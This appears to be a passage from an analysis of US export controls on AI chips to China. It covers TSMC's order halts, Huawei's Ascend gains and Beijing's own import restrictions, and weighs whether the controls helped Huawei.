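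TSMC responded by halting affected orders for chips made with processes of 16 nanometres or below unless the customer has a US licence, two people told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Affected designers can generally still use TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but not for chips with high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Leading AI chips need processes of 7 nanometres or less. The US list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and two Taiwanese companies, but no firm from mainland China. TSMC is also checking orders from foreign subsidiaries and intermediaries more closely. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had suspended some shipments too.

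One of Reuters' sources said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. Reuters does not name the designers, but it expects the change to affect technology companies that design their own chips as well as independent designers. ByteDance is an obvious candidate, since it was reportedly developing two AI processors with Broadcom and TSMC.

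The US rule was meant to weaken Chinese AI, but it has first weakened some of Huawei's domestic rivals, which can no longer use TSMC. Huawei has much less to lose because SMIC already makes its chips. These rivals will now compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited output, and if they fail to get it, their owners will need more of Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Did the controls build Huawei's market?

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won otherwise. Few private firms would have chosen Huawei's chips over Nvidia's, because Huawei's software was poor. Once they had to use Huawei's chips, their money funded its next designs and their engineers helped fix its software. DeepSeek, for example, released tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Bernstein's forecast that Huawei will far outsell Nvidia in China in 2026 is consistent with this argument.

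US officials accepted a version of this argument when they decided to allow H200 sales, but they relied on an estimate of Huawei's 2026 output that was far too high.

The main reply to the critics is that Huawei can't make enough chips to use the market it has gained. Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue in China, by its own account. If Chinese customers could buy even 10% of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would get:

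10% × 23 million ≈ 2.3 million H100e

That is more than two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's total production in the same year. On these figures, the controls have left China with much less computing power than an open market would have provided, though they may have made Huawei rich. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

Both arguments can be right because they concern different periods. Huawei was already selling everything it could make by mid-2026, so another customer losing access to Nvidia would raise Huawei's prices but not its output that year. Over several years, the extra profit may pay for new factories and better memory.

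The disagreement is therefore about whether money or equipment limits Chinese chipmakers. If money is the main limit, banning Nvidia's chips helps Huawei catch up. The evidence so far points to equipment, above all SMIC's lack of the best chipmaking machines and the shortage of HBM. American controls caused much of both problems. Selling Nvidia chips freely while keeping those controls might have hurt Huawei the most, but it would also have given Chinese AI developers far more computing power, which the controls are meant to prevent.

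### What Beijing would have done anyway

China began trying to replace foreign chips before the US restricted AI chips. Its 2015 industrial plan, "Made in China 2025", set a target of 70% domestic content for core components by 2025. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had ordered government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. Peng Cheng Laboratory's Ascend machine was running two years before the first restrictions on the A100. State laboratories and government offices would very probably have moved to Chinese chips even without the later US rules.

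Without the US controls, state buyers might have switched to domestic chips much more slowly. The 2019 measures followed the first US sanctions on Huawei that year, so even those were partly a response to Washington. State operators were still buying foreign chips in about 2024, as the China Mobile centre shows. Each new US restriction strengthened Beijing's case for switching, because it was further proof that an American supplier could be cut off without warning.

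From the summer of 2025 onwards, Beijing's policy limited legal chip imports at least as much as US law did. The US government agreed to license the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, but Nvidia's sales in China hardly recovered, even though private firms clearly wanted the H200. Sales should have recovered if US controls had been the only barrier. US law is still the more important barrier for the B200 and other Blackwell chips, which the US government has never licensed for China.

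State-funded data centres use Chinese chips directly because Beijing ordered them to, and the US controls mostly sped up a change that was already under way. Private firms turned to Ascends mainly because they couldn't get enough Nvidia chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for a million H20s as late as 2025, when Huawei was already selling the 910C. This suggests they would have kept buying American chips for years if both governments had let them.

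Offshore rental is the clearest case of US rules alone affecting Chinese firms. The firms rented chips abroad because US rules kept the best ones out of China, and Beijing is not known to have ordered them back. If they lose access to those machines in February 2027, the US rule will be the cause.
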